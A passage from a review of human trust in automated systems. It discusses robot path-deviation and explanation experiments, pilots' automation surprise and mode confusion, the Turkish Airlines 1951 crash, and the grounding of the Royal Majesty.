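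The participants also walked beside the robot instead of supervising it in the usual sense. They depended on it for protection and could not refuse the turn or ask about it. Kox and colleagues note that such dependence can make people more willing to trust a robot, and they propose repeating the test with supervisors. The instruction to follow the plan strictly probably made participants less willing to trust the robot, because the silent turn broke an order as well as an expectation. Trust may therefore have fallen further than it would have for a robot allowed to replan.

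### Preventing a fall in trust or repairing one

The explanation prevented most of the fall in trust in the riverbed mission, whereas in Webb and colleagues' experiment it did not prevent the fall but seemed to help trust recover. In that experiment, 38 people played a firefighting game for about 20 minutes with a robot teammate that could help put out the larger fires. Halfway through, the robot did not come when the player called it, because it was helping someone else leave the building, out of the player's sight. Nineteen players received only the message "I'm busy," while the other 19 learned that the robot had to help someone evacuate first. The robot came back to help after 30 seconds in both cases, and the rest of the game was identical.

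The robot did not leave a route in this game, but the situation is similar to a change of plan. The robot had changed its priorities for a good reason that its partner could not see. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 at intervals:

| Message | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy." | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Helping someone evacuate | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

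Trust fell steeply in both groups. By the end, players who knew the reason had regained 98% of the trust they had lost, while the others had regained 51%. Webb and colleagues suggest that players reacted emotionally to the refusal at first and considered the reason only later. The two experiments may also differ because the robots' decisions had different consequences. A player who needed help with a fire suffered at once from the refusal, whereas the turn towards the riverbed was supposed to lead to an earlier arrival and had not yet done any harm.

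The evidence for the recovery is mixed. On a longer questionnaire that players filled in before and after the game, trust fell by 6.35 points with the short message and by 5.79 with the reason. Webb and colleagues point out that only the first fall is statistically significant, but the two differ by only about half a point, so the questionnaire provides hardly any evidence that the reason helped. The short message was also curt, and some players may have rated the robot lower because it seemed rude rather than because it gave no reason.

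### Success, failure and outcome bias

By the end of the riverbed mission, the outcome had affected trust more than the explanation had. Participants whose mission succeeded rated the robot 1.6 points higher than those whose mission failed, which is twice the 0.8-point gap between explanation and silence. If the two effects simply add up around the final mean of 4.5, the ratings in the four groups come out roughly as follows:

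| | Mission succeeded | Mission failed |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 5.7 | 4.1 |
| Silence | 4.9 | 3.3 |

Kox and colleagues had expected the effect of the robot's success or failure to depend on whether it had explained its turn. They thought that people who had already lost trust in a silent robot would react more strongly to a failure, while those who understood the turn would be more forgiving. For example, the difference in ratings between success and failure might have been 2.2 points after silence but only 1.0 after an explanation. This would be a three-way interaction, because explanation and outcome together would affect how the ratings changed over time.

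Kox and colleagues found no significant evidence that an explanation changed how the outcome affected trust (p = 0.445). Failure lowered ratings by about as much among people who had heard the reason for the deviation as among those who had not, and success raised them by a similar amount in both groups. A robot that left its path without explanation but arrived early therefore regained much of the trust it had lost by deviating. Kox and colleagues conclude that people weigh the outcome at least as heavily as the process.

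However, the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate interaction. If ratings within each group varied by about one point, which is typical for such a scale, a test with 20 or 21 people per group could easily miss a substantial amount of forgiveness, such as an outcome effect of 2.0 points after silence but only 1.2 after an explanation.

Outcome bias means judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker could have known at the time. The 1.6-point difference could reflect outcome bias, because the robot made the same turn in every group and chance determined which outcome a participant read. But those who read about the quicksand also learned that the robot had misjudged the riverbed, which gave them good reason to trust its sensors less. A cleaner test would use a robot that judged the riverbed correctly and then lost time to an unforeseeable event, such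 as a rockfall on the far bank.

The benevolence ratings raise a further doubt, because people in the groups that would later succeed rated the robot as more benevolent even before the turn, and again just before the outcome, when they could not have known how the mission would end. Random assignment does not always even out such differences in groups this small. The effect on the overall result is probably minor. The benevolence ratings differed by 0.8 points on average over the mission, and only three of the 11 items measure benevolence, so an initial difference of that size would account for about 0.2 of the 1.6 points.

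### When the explanation is wrong

In the failed missions with a voice, the robot explained that the river had dried up, and participants then read that it had not. They probably still rated this robot higher than the silent one that made the same mistake, since there was no significant interaction. The higher ratings could reflect well-calibrated trust, or the explanation could have protected the robot from deserved distrust.

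A robot that announces its turns and explains them is easier to supervise than a silent one, even if it sometimes misjudges a river. The explanation also helps the operator calibrate her trust by showing where the mistake lay. She has reason to doubt the robot's assessment of riverbeds, but she knows that it turned to save time. However, the silent groups could work out much of this themselves by the end, because everyone read about the state of the riverbed in the description of the outcome.

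The ability ratings support the opposite conclusion. Both robots took the same route and failed in the same way, and one had also given a false report without any sign of doubt, none of which makes it the better navigator. Yet across the whole mission, the explanation accounted for more of the variation in ability ratings than in integrity ratings. There was no significant three-way interaction for ability either, so the advantage seems to have lasted after the failure.

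Better calibration would also mean a larger difference between people's trust in a robot that is right and their trust in one that is wrong, but the explanation did not increase that difference. The recording was identical in the missions that would succeed and those that would fail, so it couldn't help anyone tell them apart beforehand. Afterwards, trust differed by about 1.6 points between success and failure, with or without the explanation. The explanation raised trust by a similar amount in both cases, which prevented undertrust in a sound decision when the riverbed was dry but removed justified doubt when there was quicksand. The effect is therefore better described as protecting trust, which improves calibration only if the robot's reasons are usually true.

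In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) mention two benefits that researchers have claimed for explanations. A better understanding of how a robot makes decisions should make people's trust more accurate, and hand-written explanations can help maintain trust in a system that is not 100% reliable. These benefits can conflict when a system makes many mistakes, because accurate trust would then mean trusting it less.

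Explanations are more likely to improve calibration if they vary with how well the robot is working. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023) describes an experiment in which participants carried out three missions with a robot that assessed locations. One version of the robot was always right, while another had a faulty camera. Some participants received only the robot's assessment, while others also received its level of confidence or what two or three of its sensors had observed. Among those with the faulty robot, better explanations were associated with better decisions, presumably because participants could tell from low confidence or an odd reading which assessments to doubt. By the same logic, a message that the riverbed was 60% likely to be dry would have given participants some warning of the quicksand.

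Doubting a robot helps little if people follow it anyway. *The Development of Overtrust* describes an experiment by Robinette and colleagues in which a robot first demonstrated how it would lead people to an exit, and failed in half of the demonstrations. The researchers then spread smoke and set off a fire alarm. People followed the robot even after a failed demonstration, and even when they noticed it was going the wrong way. In the virtual emergencies the group had staged earlier, people did not follow a faulty robot.

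*The Development of Overtrust* suggests that real danger may increase the risk of overtrust, possibly because people shift responsibility onto the robot. If so, Lyons and colleagues' finding about responsibility may matter for behaviour as well as blame. The riverbed experiment provides no evidence on this because its participants had no choice but to follow. Their ratings do not show how many would have chosen to walk into the quicksand.

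### Errors and deliberate choices

People who learn why something went wrong do not always calibrate their trust well. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) sent 44 students on two virtual reconnaissance missions each, led by a partner who could detect explosives. The partner was a soldier for half the students and a four-legged robot, controlled by a hidden experimenter, for the other half. Shortly after the partner's second instruction, a harmless but startling explosion went off a few metres ahead.

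The students then heard one of two explanations. In one mission, the explanation was that the partner had failed to advise them correctly because its sensor was too weak to detect the explosive. In the other, it was that the partner had deliberately sent them by the quickest route because they were losing time. Both explanations acknowledged that the student had been in danger. Students rated the partner from 1 to 5 on each quality. The ratings for the soldier and the robot did not differ significantly, so the table combines them.

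| Explanation | Quality | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The students' ratings of the partner's ability partly recovered after either explanation. Their ratings of its benevolence and integrity returned almost to their starting levels after they heard about the weak sensor. After they heard about the deliberate choice, integrity ratings hardly changed and benevolence ratings fell further. The students also liked the partner less then, but were not significantly less willing to take it on another mission.

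The students were arguably right to see their partner as less benevolent, since they had learned that it would put them at risk to save time, which they may not have suspected before. Their recovered confidence in its ability after the error is harder to justify. Nobody had repaired the sensor, and the explanation gave the students a specific reason to expect it to miss the next explosive too.

Kox and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the recovery. The admission of failure may have worked as an apology, or the students may have blamed the sensor rather than the partner. Some of their written answers do distinguish between the sensor and the partner. That distinction makes sense when the partner is a soldier, who could pick up a better detector. But someone following a robot that relies on the sensor to find explosives is in the same danger whichever part she blames.

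The robot at the river had also made a deliberate choice, and hearing the reason kept trust in it stable. The results probably differed because a faster route across dry ground served the participants' own goal without seeming to endanger them, while a faster route past explosives put them at risk.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about path deviations, because the partner did not leave a route that the students knew. It also had no group without an explanation, so part of the recovery may have come from walking on unharmed for a while. But the students walked on unharmed in both missions, so this cannot account for the difference between the explanations.

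### Explaining the expected behaviour in advance

The explanations described so far came when the robot changed course or after something had gone wrong. Kox and colleagues also endorse a proposal by Lyons and colleagues that either the robot should ask for permission before it does something unplanned, or people should agree beforehand on the conditions under which it may act on its own.

Rosenthal and Carter (2020) tested a simpler kind of advance explanation in *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*. Sixty people supervised a small robot as it drove across three maps, each about a metre square. They had to press a button whenever it entered a certain kind of square, such as the comets on a map of space, while also playing Snake, a computer game in which the player steers a growing chain of squares around obstacles. They could not pause the game. Before each run, half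 the participants were also told that the robot was "programmed to avoid" those map squares. Each participant saw one run without an error, one with an early error and one with a late error, in varying order.

Rosenthal and Carter wanted to measure neglect tolerance, which in this experiment meant participants' willingness to leave the robot alone and get on with their own task. They inferred attention from the game, without eye tracking, and took fewer key presses and more crashes as signs that a participant was watching the robot. They compared these figures in 20-second periods around the moments when an error could occur.

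The explanation made no overall difference to how people played, though it may have helped at first. On the first two maps, participants who had heard it pressed more keys and crashed less often, but by the third map the groups were about equal. Rosenthal and Carter conclude that the explanation made up for the robot's novelty until everyone was familiar with it. The statistical support is weak, because the change across the maps was significant but the differences between the groups on each map were not. All participants also saw the maps in the same order, so something about the third map could have produced the same pattern.

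The early effect, if it is real, may not have been desirable. Participants who had heard the explanation seem to have watched the robot less, although it would enter forbidden squares in two of its three runs. Rosenthal and Carter acknowledge that their wording could have led people to assume that the robot would not make errors. But these participants were not significantly slower to report the errors, so they may have been dividing their attention more efficiently rather than being complacent.

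The questionnaires showed no effect of the explanation on trust, although errors lowered the ratings of trust, reliability and dependability. The explanation seemed to affect how people interpreted an error. Participants rated how much the robot was malfunctioning on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 1.5 after a run without an error, 2.2 after an early error and 2.3 after a late one. Participants who had heard the explanation gave significantly higher ratings after an error than participants gave after error-free runs. Without the explanation, ratings after an error fell between these two and did not differ significantly from either. Both groups saw the robot enter the same squares, but only those who had heard the explanation knew it was supposed to avoid them.

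## Automation surprise and mode confusion among airline pilots

Airline pilots know far more about their automation than Rosenthal and Carter's participants knew about their robot, but the automation still surprises them. Researchers have studied these surprises since the 1980s through interviews, simulator flights, questionnaires and accident investigations. Most of this research examines what pilots notice and understand, and little of it measures trust.

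### From pilots' questions to simulator studies

The first "glass cockpit" airliners replaced many dials with screens and had a computer that could fly a programmed route. In *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, Wiener (1989) reported on a three-year study of crews at two US airlines who flew one of these aircraft, the Boeing 757. The pilots were generally enthusiastic but had mixed feelings about how the automation affected their workload, errors and ability to manage the flight.

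Woods and Sarter later extended a list of pilots' questions from Wiener's work. Their list includes "What is it doing now?", "How did I get into this mode?" and the warning "Unless you stare at it, changes can creep in." The warning is the most relevant to trust, because a pilot who has to stare at the automation can't rely on it while doing something else.

After surveying Airbus A320 pilots, Sarter and Woods turned to full-mission simulation, in which a crew flies a complete trip in a simulator. In *Team play with a powerful and independent agent* (Sarter and Woods, 2000), they define mode awareness as knowledge and understanding of the automation's current and future status and behaviour, and argue that a lack of it is not simply a pilot's problem. A simulator suits this research because the experimenter always knows which mode the automation is in and can check whether the crew knows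 too. But the experimenter chooses the events, so simulator studies can't show how often surprises happen on ordinary flights.

Woods and Sarter describe the evidence as a funnel, with the variety of problems they saw in full-mission simulations at the top, occasional problems in everyday flying below that, and a small number of accidents at the bottom. They link the problems to the automation's design and to pilots' training.

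### Indirect mode changes

Pilots can program a whole route into the flight management computer or set a single target, such as a heading or an altitude, on the mode control panel. The flight mode annunciator, a strip of abbreviations at the top of each pilot's main display, shows the modes in use. The automation can also switch modes by itself, which is called an indirect mode change.

Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, describe a climb in which an indirect mode change defeats a pilot's command. With invented altitudes, it goes like this:

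1. The pilot sets 10,000 feet on the panel, and the aircraft climbs.
2. At 9,200 feet, the automation switches to altitude capture, a mode for levelling off at the target. The pilot has not touched anything.
3. The controller changes the instruction to 9,000 feet, which is already below the aircraft.
4. The pilot sets 9,000 feet on the panel, but the automation does not respond to the new target in capture mode.
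5. The aircraft keeps climbing and does not level off at any altitude.

The height at which capture begins varies with the aircraft's speed and rate of climb, and the crew cannot set it. The cockpit displays only sometimes show when capture begins. A pilot may therefore have changed the target altitude successfully on many earlier climbs, always just before capture began, and concluded that a new target always works.

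A second example comes from the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), which brought together regulators, companies and researchers and reported to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). An aircraft may be descending in a mode that follows a calculated vertical path. If it cannot stay on that path while keeping the crew's chosen balance between fuel and time, the automation switches to a mode that prioritizes speed. The aircraft can then drift off the path and cross the next waypoint too high. The designers intended this switch, so it is not a malfunction. Whether it is the right choice depends on whether the crew needed the speed or the altitude more.

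### Attention to mode changes

After an indirect mode change, the annunciator displays the new mode with a box around it for the first few seconds, but pilots often don't look. *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (Dekker, 2009) cites a study by Mumaw, Sarter and Wickens that recorded whether pilots looked at the annunciator while the box was there and in the 10 seconds after it disappeared.

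| Kind of mode change | Not looked at while boxed | Still not looked at 10 seconds later |
|---|---|---|
| Made by the pilot | 53% | 32% |
| Automatic and expected | 45% | 29% |
| Automatic and unexpected | 62% | 40% |

Pilots were most likely to miss the mode changes they did not expect, which are the ones most likely to surprise them. They seem to look at the annunciator when they expect something new there. A pilot who does not expect a mode change therefore has little reason to look for it, and the annunciator does little to correct her mental model.

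Airlines have tried to solve this by requiring pilots to check each new mode and call it out. In another study that Dekker cites, researchers tracked the eyes of both pilots on 12 flights with 512 mode changes. The crews followed the full procedure for only 29 of them (about 6%). This figure overstates the problem, because a pilot who says nothing may still know the mode, for example because they just selected it. But for about 40% of the changes, the crews didn't look at the annunciator at all.

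The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group examined observers' accounts of crews on normal flights and found that calling out modes correctly did not fully protect crews from mode confusion. Crews who avoided it did so by anticipating what a mode would do, and they briefed each other in more detail than the procedures required. Several airlines told the group that they had emphasised modes too much and the resulting flight path too little.

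### Explaining five surprises

Pilots need a good mental model of the automation to anticipate what a mode will do. Mauro and colleagues tested the mental models of 202 airline pilots by asking them to explain surprises in writing, and 178 of the questionnaires were usable. In each of the five scenarios, the aircraft departs from the path the pilot wanted, although the automation is working properly. All the pilots received the takeoff scenario, and each of the other four went to half of them.

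An explanation was acceptable if it gave an accurate cause, even without describing how that cause produced the behaviour. Pilots could give several explanations for each scenario, and the table leaves out those who gave both acceptable and unacceptable ones.

| Scenario | Gave only acceptable explanations | Gave none |
|---|---|---|
| After a sharp turn, the aircraft overshoots the localizer (the radio beam along the runway's centreline) | 83% | 9% |
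| The aircraft keeps climbing after the pilot sets a lower altitude | 49% | 42% |
| After takeoff, the aircraft flies straight ahead despite a command to turn away from a hill | 48% | 32% |
| The aircraft holds its heading instead of joining the approach to a new runway | 29% | 58% |
| The aircraft misses the altitude limits on a programmed descent (vertical navigation) | 21% | 61% |

The abstract gives the range as 19% to 86%, but these figures appear to be the table's counts of pilots, 19 of 89 for the descent and 86 of 178 for the takeoff.

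Mauro and colleagues conclude that pilots understood the automation less as it became more complex. The localizer scenario is the simplest, because an aircraft flown by hand at the same speed and angle would also overshoot. The climb and takeoff scenarios depend on rules that have no equivalent in manual flying. The last two depend on calculations that pilots can't see. In the runway scenario, the computer builds each approach backwards from its runway, so a change of runway can leave a gap in the route, where the aircraft may hold its last heading. If the pilot changes the runway before the aircraft reaches a point that both approaches share, there is no gap and the aircraft turns as she expects.

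This ordering is plausible, but it rests on only five scenarios, and pilots may have encountered localizer overshoots more often. The questionnaire also asked about situations that might not apply to the pilot's current aircraft, which could make pilots' knowledge of their own automation look worse than it is. On the other hand, they answered at a desk, without having to fly at the same time.

Neither rank nor flying hours predicted who could explain the scenarios, although the captains averaged about 9,400 hours in automated aircraft and the first officers about 2,100. The captains nevertheless rated the flight management computer as more reliable, more predictable and easier to understand than the first officers did. In Lee and See's terms, thousands of uneventful hours had given the captains more evidence about the computer's performance, but apparently not a better understanding of its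 process. Their higher reliability ratings may well be accurate, since these computers rarely malfunction, but their greater confidence that they understood the computer is harder to justify. Still, pilots who rated the computer as more predictable gave better explanations overall.

### How common surprises are

De Boer and Hurts (2017), in *Automation surprise*, surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each had about three surprises a year, or roughly one in every 110 flights for the typical pilot in the sample, who flew 28 flights a month. Fewer than 10% of the surprises put the aircraft in an undesired state, such as the wrong altitude, so a pilot would have one of these more serious surprises about every three years. One pilot reported damage to the aircraft.

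In a typical account, a pilot programmed a new approach when the aircraft was already on its way in. In the mode that follows the programmed route, the aircraft can then turn back to where the approach begins. The pilot knew why this happened but was still briefly surprised. Such a case should change what the pilot expects of the automation, but it gives her little reason to trust it less.

Surprises were more common among less experienced pilots, in more complex modes and during duty periods longer than eight hours. The first finding seems to conflict with the results of Mauro and colleagues. Perhaps experienced pilots learn what the automation usually does without learning why, which would make them harder to surprise but no better at explaining a surprise.

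The true frequency of mode confusion is probably higher than three times a year, because pilots can report only the misunderstandings they discovered. If a pilot misjudges a mode but selects another before the mistake has any effect, she will have no surprise to remember. The survey also relied on volunteers' memories, and pilots who had recently had a surprise may have been more willing to take part.

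Investigators had cited mode selection errors in 27% of the accidents that the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group reviewed, and in roughly a quarter the pilots had been overconfident in the automation. Rankin, Woltjer and Field (2016), in *Sensemaking following surprise in the cockpit*, put the number of accidents reviewed at 26, so each figure represents only about seven accidents. Sarter and Woods both belonged to the group, so its findings are not wholly independent of their earlier research.

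The group also found that some pilots relied on automation for reasons that had little to do with trusting it. Some lacked confidence in their own manual flying, and some airlines directed pilots to use the automation instead of flying by hand.

Its analysis of incident reports found that sideways departures from the intended route often occurred together with errors in using the flight management computer. The aircraft generally followed the programmed route well, but the pilots had programmed the wrong one. The crew's display can hide this kind of deviation because the aircraft appears to be on course when compared with the programmed route. A controller who compares its position with the assigned route will see the deviation.

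### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 crashed just short of the runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Dekker investigated the crew's part in the accident for the Dutch Safety Board. The captain, an instructor, had almost 11,000 hours on the 737. The first officer was new to the type and still in training, so a safety pilot sat behind them.

The accident began with a faulty radio altimeter, an instrument that measures height above the ground. The aircraft had two, and the left one read about minus 8 feet in flight. The crew knew something was wrong with it. At 8,000 feet a landing gear warning had sounded for no apparent reason, and the captain had remarked on the radio altimeter. They were using the right autopilot, whose computer had its own altimeter, and their training and manuals gave them reason to think the left one therefore didn't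 matter.

The autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, always took its height reading from the left altimeter, whichever autopilot was flying. On this version of the aircraft, it also did not compare the two altimeters. Dekker found neither fact in the manuals or training available to pilots.

The controller had turned the aircraft towards the runway at short range while keeping it at 2,000 feet, which left it above the glideslope, the radio beam that marks the descent to the runway. To reach the beam from above, the crew selected a mode that descends at a chosen rate. The aircraft was then no longer holding its altitude, its flaps were out, and the autothrottle had a height reading below zero. These conditions triggered a landing mode, and within a second the autothrottle reduced the engines to idle and kept them there. In that mode it did not maintain the selected speed or protect the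 aircraft from flying too slowly.

The reduced thrust looked normal because the crew needed to descend and slow down at the same time, which a Boeing 737 can hardly do without idle thrust. The annunciator read RETARD, which is also the label for a harmless mode that reduces thrust in an ordinary descent. A pilot who knew the modes in detail might have noticed that neither kind of RETARD belonged with the descent mode the crew had just selected. Dekker thinks the first officer, on his 17th flight in a Boeing 737, was unlikely to have had that knowledge ready.

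| Time (UTC) | Event | Height (feet) | Speed (knots) | Target speed (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:24:14 | Autothrottle enters landing mode | 2,000 | Slowing | 160 |
| 09:24:46 | Aircraft reaches the glideslope | About 1,330 | 169 | 160 |
| About 09:25:05 | Captain calls "One thousand feet" | 1,000 | 160 | 160 |
| About 09:25:20 | Speed falls below the new target | About 750 | 144 | 144 |
| 09:25:48 | Stall warning shakes the control columns | Just over 400 | Not stated | 144 |
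| 09:26:02 | Impact | 0 | Not stated | – |

For about 70 seconds, the aircraft did what the crew wanted. The first sign of trouble in its speed came at about 09:25:20, when the autothrottle should have increased thrust to hold 144 knots but did not. According to the times in the table, the aircraft had been losing about one knot per second, and it kept slowing at that rate. To detect the problem, the crew would have had to notice that an expected change had not happened. They spent the next 28 seconds completing the landing checklist, and by the time the aircraft passed 500 feet, its speed was down to about 110 knots.

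Dekker calls this an unusual automation surprise because the aircraft kept doing something expected for too long, whereas crews normally discover a misunderstanding when the aircraft does something unexpected. He finds that the flight also met Woods and Sarter's conditions for surprise, and he adds another condition, a non-routine situation with a high workload.

The right autopilot helped to hide the autothrottle's failure by keeping the aircraft on the glideslope. In this phase of flight, the autothrottle was meant to control speed. As the speed fell, the autopilot, which had a correct height, raised the aircraft's nose to hold the path. A supervisor who judged the automation by that path would have seen the aircraft following the planned line as it approached a stall.

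When the stall warning began, someone pushed the thrust levers halfway forward, but the autothrottle pulled them back to idle. Dekker sees this as a possible sign that the crew still didn't know which mode the autothrottle was in. The crew disconnected it three seconds after the warning began and applied full power, but it was too late to recover.

The crew had good reason to distrust the left altimeter, and the safety pilot announced its failure 72 seconds before the stall warning. But they did not distrust the autothrottle enough. To calibrate their trust in it, they needed to know that it depended on that altimeter. More distrust of automation in general might have made them watch the speed more closely, and after the accident the manufacturer advised crews to monitor more closely and intervene earlier. Dekker objects that people are poor at watching reliable machines for rare failures,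 and that the advice does not change the aircraft, so one bad sensor can have the same effect again.

### Two accounts of automation surprise

Dekker's objection is part of a wider dispute over whether surprise comes mainly from individual pilots' lapses of attention or from the difficulty of making sense of a complicated system.

The individual-cognition account comes from a 2010 model by Parasuraman and Manzey. While the automation shows no sign of trouble, the operator becomes more prone to complacency and checks it less. She then misses information, loses track of the situation and is surprised when something goes wrong. Even one clear failure may reduce her trust considerably. The model assumes some standard of optimal attention that her checking fails to meet. On this account, the crew of flight 1951 trusted the autothrottle too much and checked the speed too rarely.

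In the sensemaking account, people interpret what they see through a frame, their current understanding of the situation. The frame determines what they expect and therefore where they look. They are surprised when something no longer fits the frame, and they then have to extend it or find another. On this account, the crew's frame was that the engines were idling to slow the aircraft down, and everything they saw for 70 seconds fitted it.

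Rankin and colleagues developed this account from interviews with 20 pilots, who described 48 surprises. In one, a crew heard a warning during descent that their airspeed sensors disagreed, although all the indicators showed the same speed. They first thought the warning was faulty. After a second warning, they looked for an explanation that would account for both. Then the autothrottle added power and the aircraft began to climb. The captain disconnected the autothrottle and autopilot and flew by hand, still without knowing the cause. He recalled that he believed the system at first and that the confusion lasted three or four minutes.

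The pilot kept relying on the automation after two warnings and stopped only when the aircraft deviated from its path. Several other pilots also said they could not explain a problem but knew enough not to trust the automation. However, Rankin and colleagues treat these accounts as approximate and did not try to count how often each pattern occurred. Fourteen of the 20 pilots were instructors or examiners, who may be more willing than most pilots to take over.

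The two accounts lead to different remedies. If complacency is the main cause, airlines should make pilots more resistant to it. If the main cause is a frame that fits too well, pilots need practice with ambiguous and conflicting information, and designers need to make the automation easier to understand.

### A test of the two accounts

De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, used the Dutch survey to test the accounts against each other. They derived three pairs of predictions and compared them with 180 pilots' reports of their most recent surprise.

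| Question | Individual-cognition prediction | Sensemaking prediction | Pilots' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did trust fall? | Yes, considerably | Not necessarily | 59% reported no change, and 9% a loss in the upper half of the scale |
| Who discovered it? | An alert or a colleague | The pilot | 89% said they had noticed it themselves |
| What caused it? | Too much trust or poor awareness of the situation | Too little knowledge of the automation | 63% named a malfunction, and smaller shares named other causes |

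De Boer and Dekker conclude that all three results favour the sensemaking account. Their evidence is weaker than this conclusion implies, partly because the two accounts' predictions are less opposed than they appear in the table. In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, trust can fall sharply after a single failure but need not, so the model is compatible with 41% of pilots reporting some loss. The statistical tests show only that the answers were not spread evenly across the options, and neither account would predict an even spread.

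The answers about who discovered the surprise are also hard to interpret. De Boer and Dekker acknowledge that pilots may remember surprises they caught themselves more readily than those a colleague pointed out. A pilot who monitors too rarely may also still be the first to notice when the aircraft turns the wrong way, and the survey did not record how late the surprise was discovered.

Pilots most often gave "malfunction" as the cause of an automation surprise. Because aviation systems are so reliable, De Boer and Dekker interpret most of these answers as a lack of understanding. They may be right, since pilots often can't tell a fault from a correct response they don't understand. But this interpretation counts the most common answer as support for the account they prefer, so the evidence on causes depends on whether one accepts it.

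De Boer and Dekker's percentages also make overtrust look rarer than it was. Thirty-eight pilots named too much trust or complacency as a cause, which they report as 12%. That is a share of the 315 causes pilots named, but the 63% for malfunction must be a share of the 180 surprises, because 63% of 315 is more than the number of pilots. As a share of the surprises, overtrust comes to 21%. Lack of knowledge about the aircraft's systems was at 19%, so if that figure is also a share of the surprises, pilots blamed the two about equally often.

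Dekker had already taken a side in this dispute. He had argued since at least 2004 that terms such as complacency explain little, and he and De Boer write that such terms "only blame the operator". The predictions also probably came after the data, because Hurts and de Boer presented survey results on automation surprise in 2014, two years before Rankin and colleagues published their model.

The two accounts may apply to different events. De Boer and Dekker limit their conclusion to routine operations, where most surprises are brief and harmless. Overconfidence may matter more in the rare cases that end in an accident, as the FAA group's figure of roughly a quarter suggests. But investigators judge overconfidence after learning the outcome, which makes almost any trust in the automation look excessive.

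### What pilots' trust ratings measured

The most direct evidence on trust from these studies is a single question in the Dutch survey. Pilots rated how much their trust in the system had changed as a result of their last surprise, from 1 (no change) to 6 (much less trust). The scale had no option for increased trust, so a pilot who had been impressed by the automation's response could only report no change. The answers also depended on pilots' memory of how much they had trusted the system before.

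Even so, most pilots' trust was plausibly stable. A pilot who has had 9 surprises in 1,000 flights and counts each one as a failure would put the automation's success rate at 99.1%. Another surprise on the next flight would lower that estimate only to 99.0%. Participants in the robot experiments had no such long record. A careful individual observer's trust would therefore also remain stable after a surprise, so stable trust does not favour the sensemaking account.

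Whether the pilots' trust was well calibrated depends on what caused the surprise, because trust should fall after a malfunction but need not fall after a misunderstanding. About 113 of the 180 pilots named a malfunction as a cause of their surprise, and 106 said their trust had not changed, so at least 39 must have believed that something had malfunctioned and still trusted the system as much as before. If they were right about the malfunction, some of them may have trusted the system too much. If De Boer and Dekker are right that most reported malfunctions were misunderstandings, these pilots' trust may have been justified even though they were mistaken about the cause.

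To settle this, researchers would need to know what actually happened in each case and have trust ratings from before and after it. They would also have to ask about each part of the automation separately. A single question about "the system" would have made little sense to the crew of flight 1951, who distrusted one altimeter but relied on an autothrottle that used it.

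## The grounding of the Royal Majesty, where the deviation was not displayed

The crew of flight 1951 had a working speed display that could have warned them earlier, but on the cruise ship Royal Majesty, the displays that should have revealed a deviation showed the ship on its route. At 22:25 on 10 June 1995, the ship ran aground on a shoal 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. (Distances at sea are in nautical miles of 1,852 metres.) None of the 1,509 people on board was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), reconstructs the voyage from the officers' testimony, the ship's records and tests of its equipment.

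### A loose cable and a growing offset

The ship left Bermuda at about noon on 9 June for Boston, normally a 41-hour trip. Its autopilot followed a programmed route using positions from a GPS receiver. The receiver's antenna was on the roof of the bridge, where its cable lay unsecured in an area crew members sometimes crossed. The cable separated from the antenna, and investigators could not determine whether someone had tripped over it, kicked it or damaged it during maintenance.

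Satellite data first dropped out at 12:52, returned briefly at 13:09 and stopped for good at 13:11. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which starts from the last known position and adds the distance travelled in the direction the ship is heading. The receiver took the heading from the ship's gyrocompass and the speed from its speed log. If a ship heads due north at 19 knots for an hour, dead reckoning puts it 19 miles north of where it started, even if the wind has also pushed it half a mile west.

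The wind had much the same effect on the Royal Majesty. It blew from the east-northeast at about 16 knots, and the NTSB estimates that this could create a current of 0.32 knots, enough to carry the ship about 8 miles in a day. The wind also pushed against the ship's high sides. By the time of the grounding, the receiver had been without satellite data for about 33.2 hours, so the offset had grown at an average rate of:

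17 miles ÷ 33.2 hours ≈ 0.51 miles per hour

For a ship making 19 knots, that is a difference of only about 1.5 degrees between the planned and actual directions. The table shows how far off course the ship would have been if the offset had grown steadily.

| Time | Hours without satellite data | Offset at a steady rate (miles) | Evidence in the accident report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June, 13:11 | 0 | 0 | Satellite data stop |
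| 10 June, 13:11 | 24 | 12.3 | None |
| 10 June, 19:20 | 30.1 | 15.4 | The ship probably passes a buoy 15 miles from the one its officers expect |
| 10 June, 20:45 | 31.6 | 16.1 | Fishermen see a cruise ship about 16 miles west of the shipping lanes |
| 10 June, 22:25 | 33.2 | 17.0 | The ship runs aground |

The steady rate is a simplification because winds and currents vary, but it closely matches the two evening sightings, which were not used in the calculation.

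### Why the map showed the ship on course

A navigation display can only compare the plan with the position it receives, which may be wrong. There are therefore two deviations to consider:

displayed deviation = estimated position − plan

true deviation = actual position − plan

Subtracting the first from the second gives:

true deviation = displayed deviation + (actual position − estimated position)

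The term in brackets is the error in the position estimate, which grew to about 17 miles on the Royal Majesty while the displayed deviation stayed close to zero. When the captain checked the displays sometime after 20:30, they showed the ship within 200 metres of its planned track, but it was about 16 miles away.

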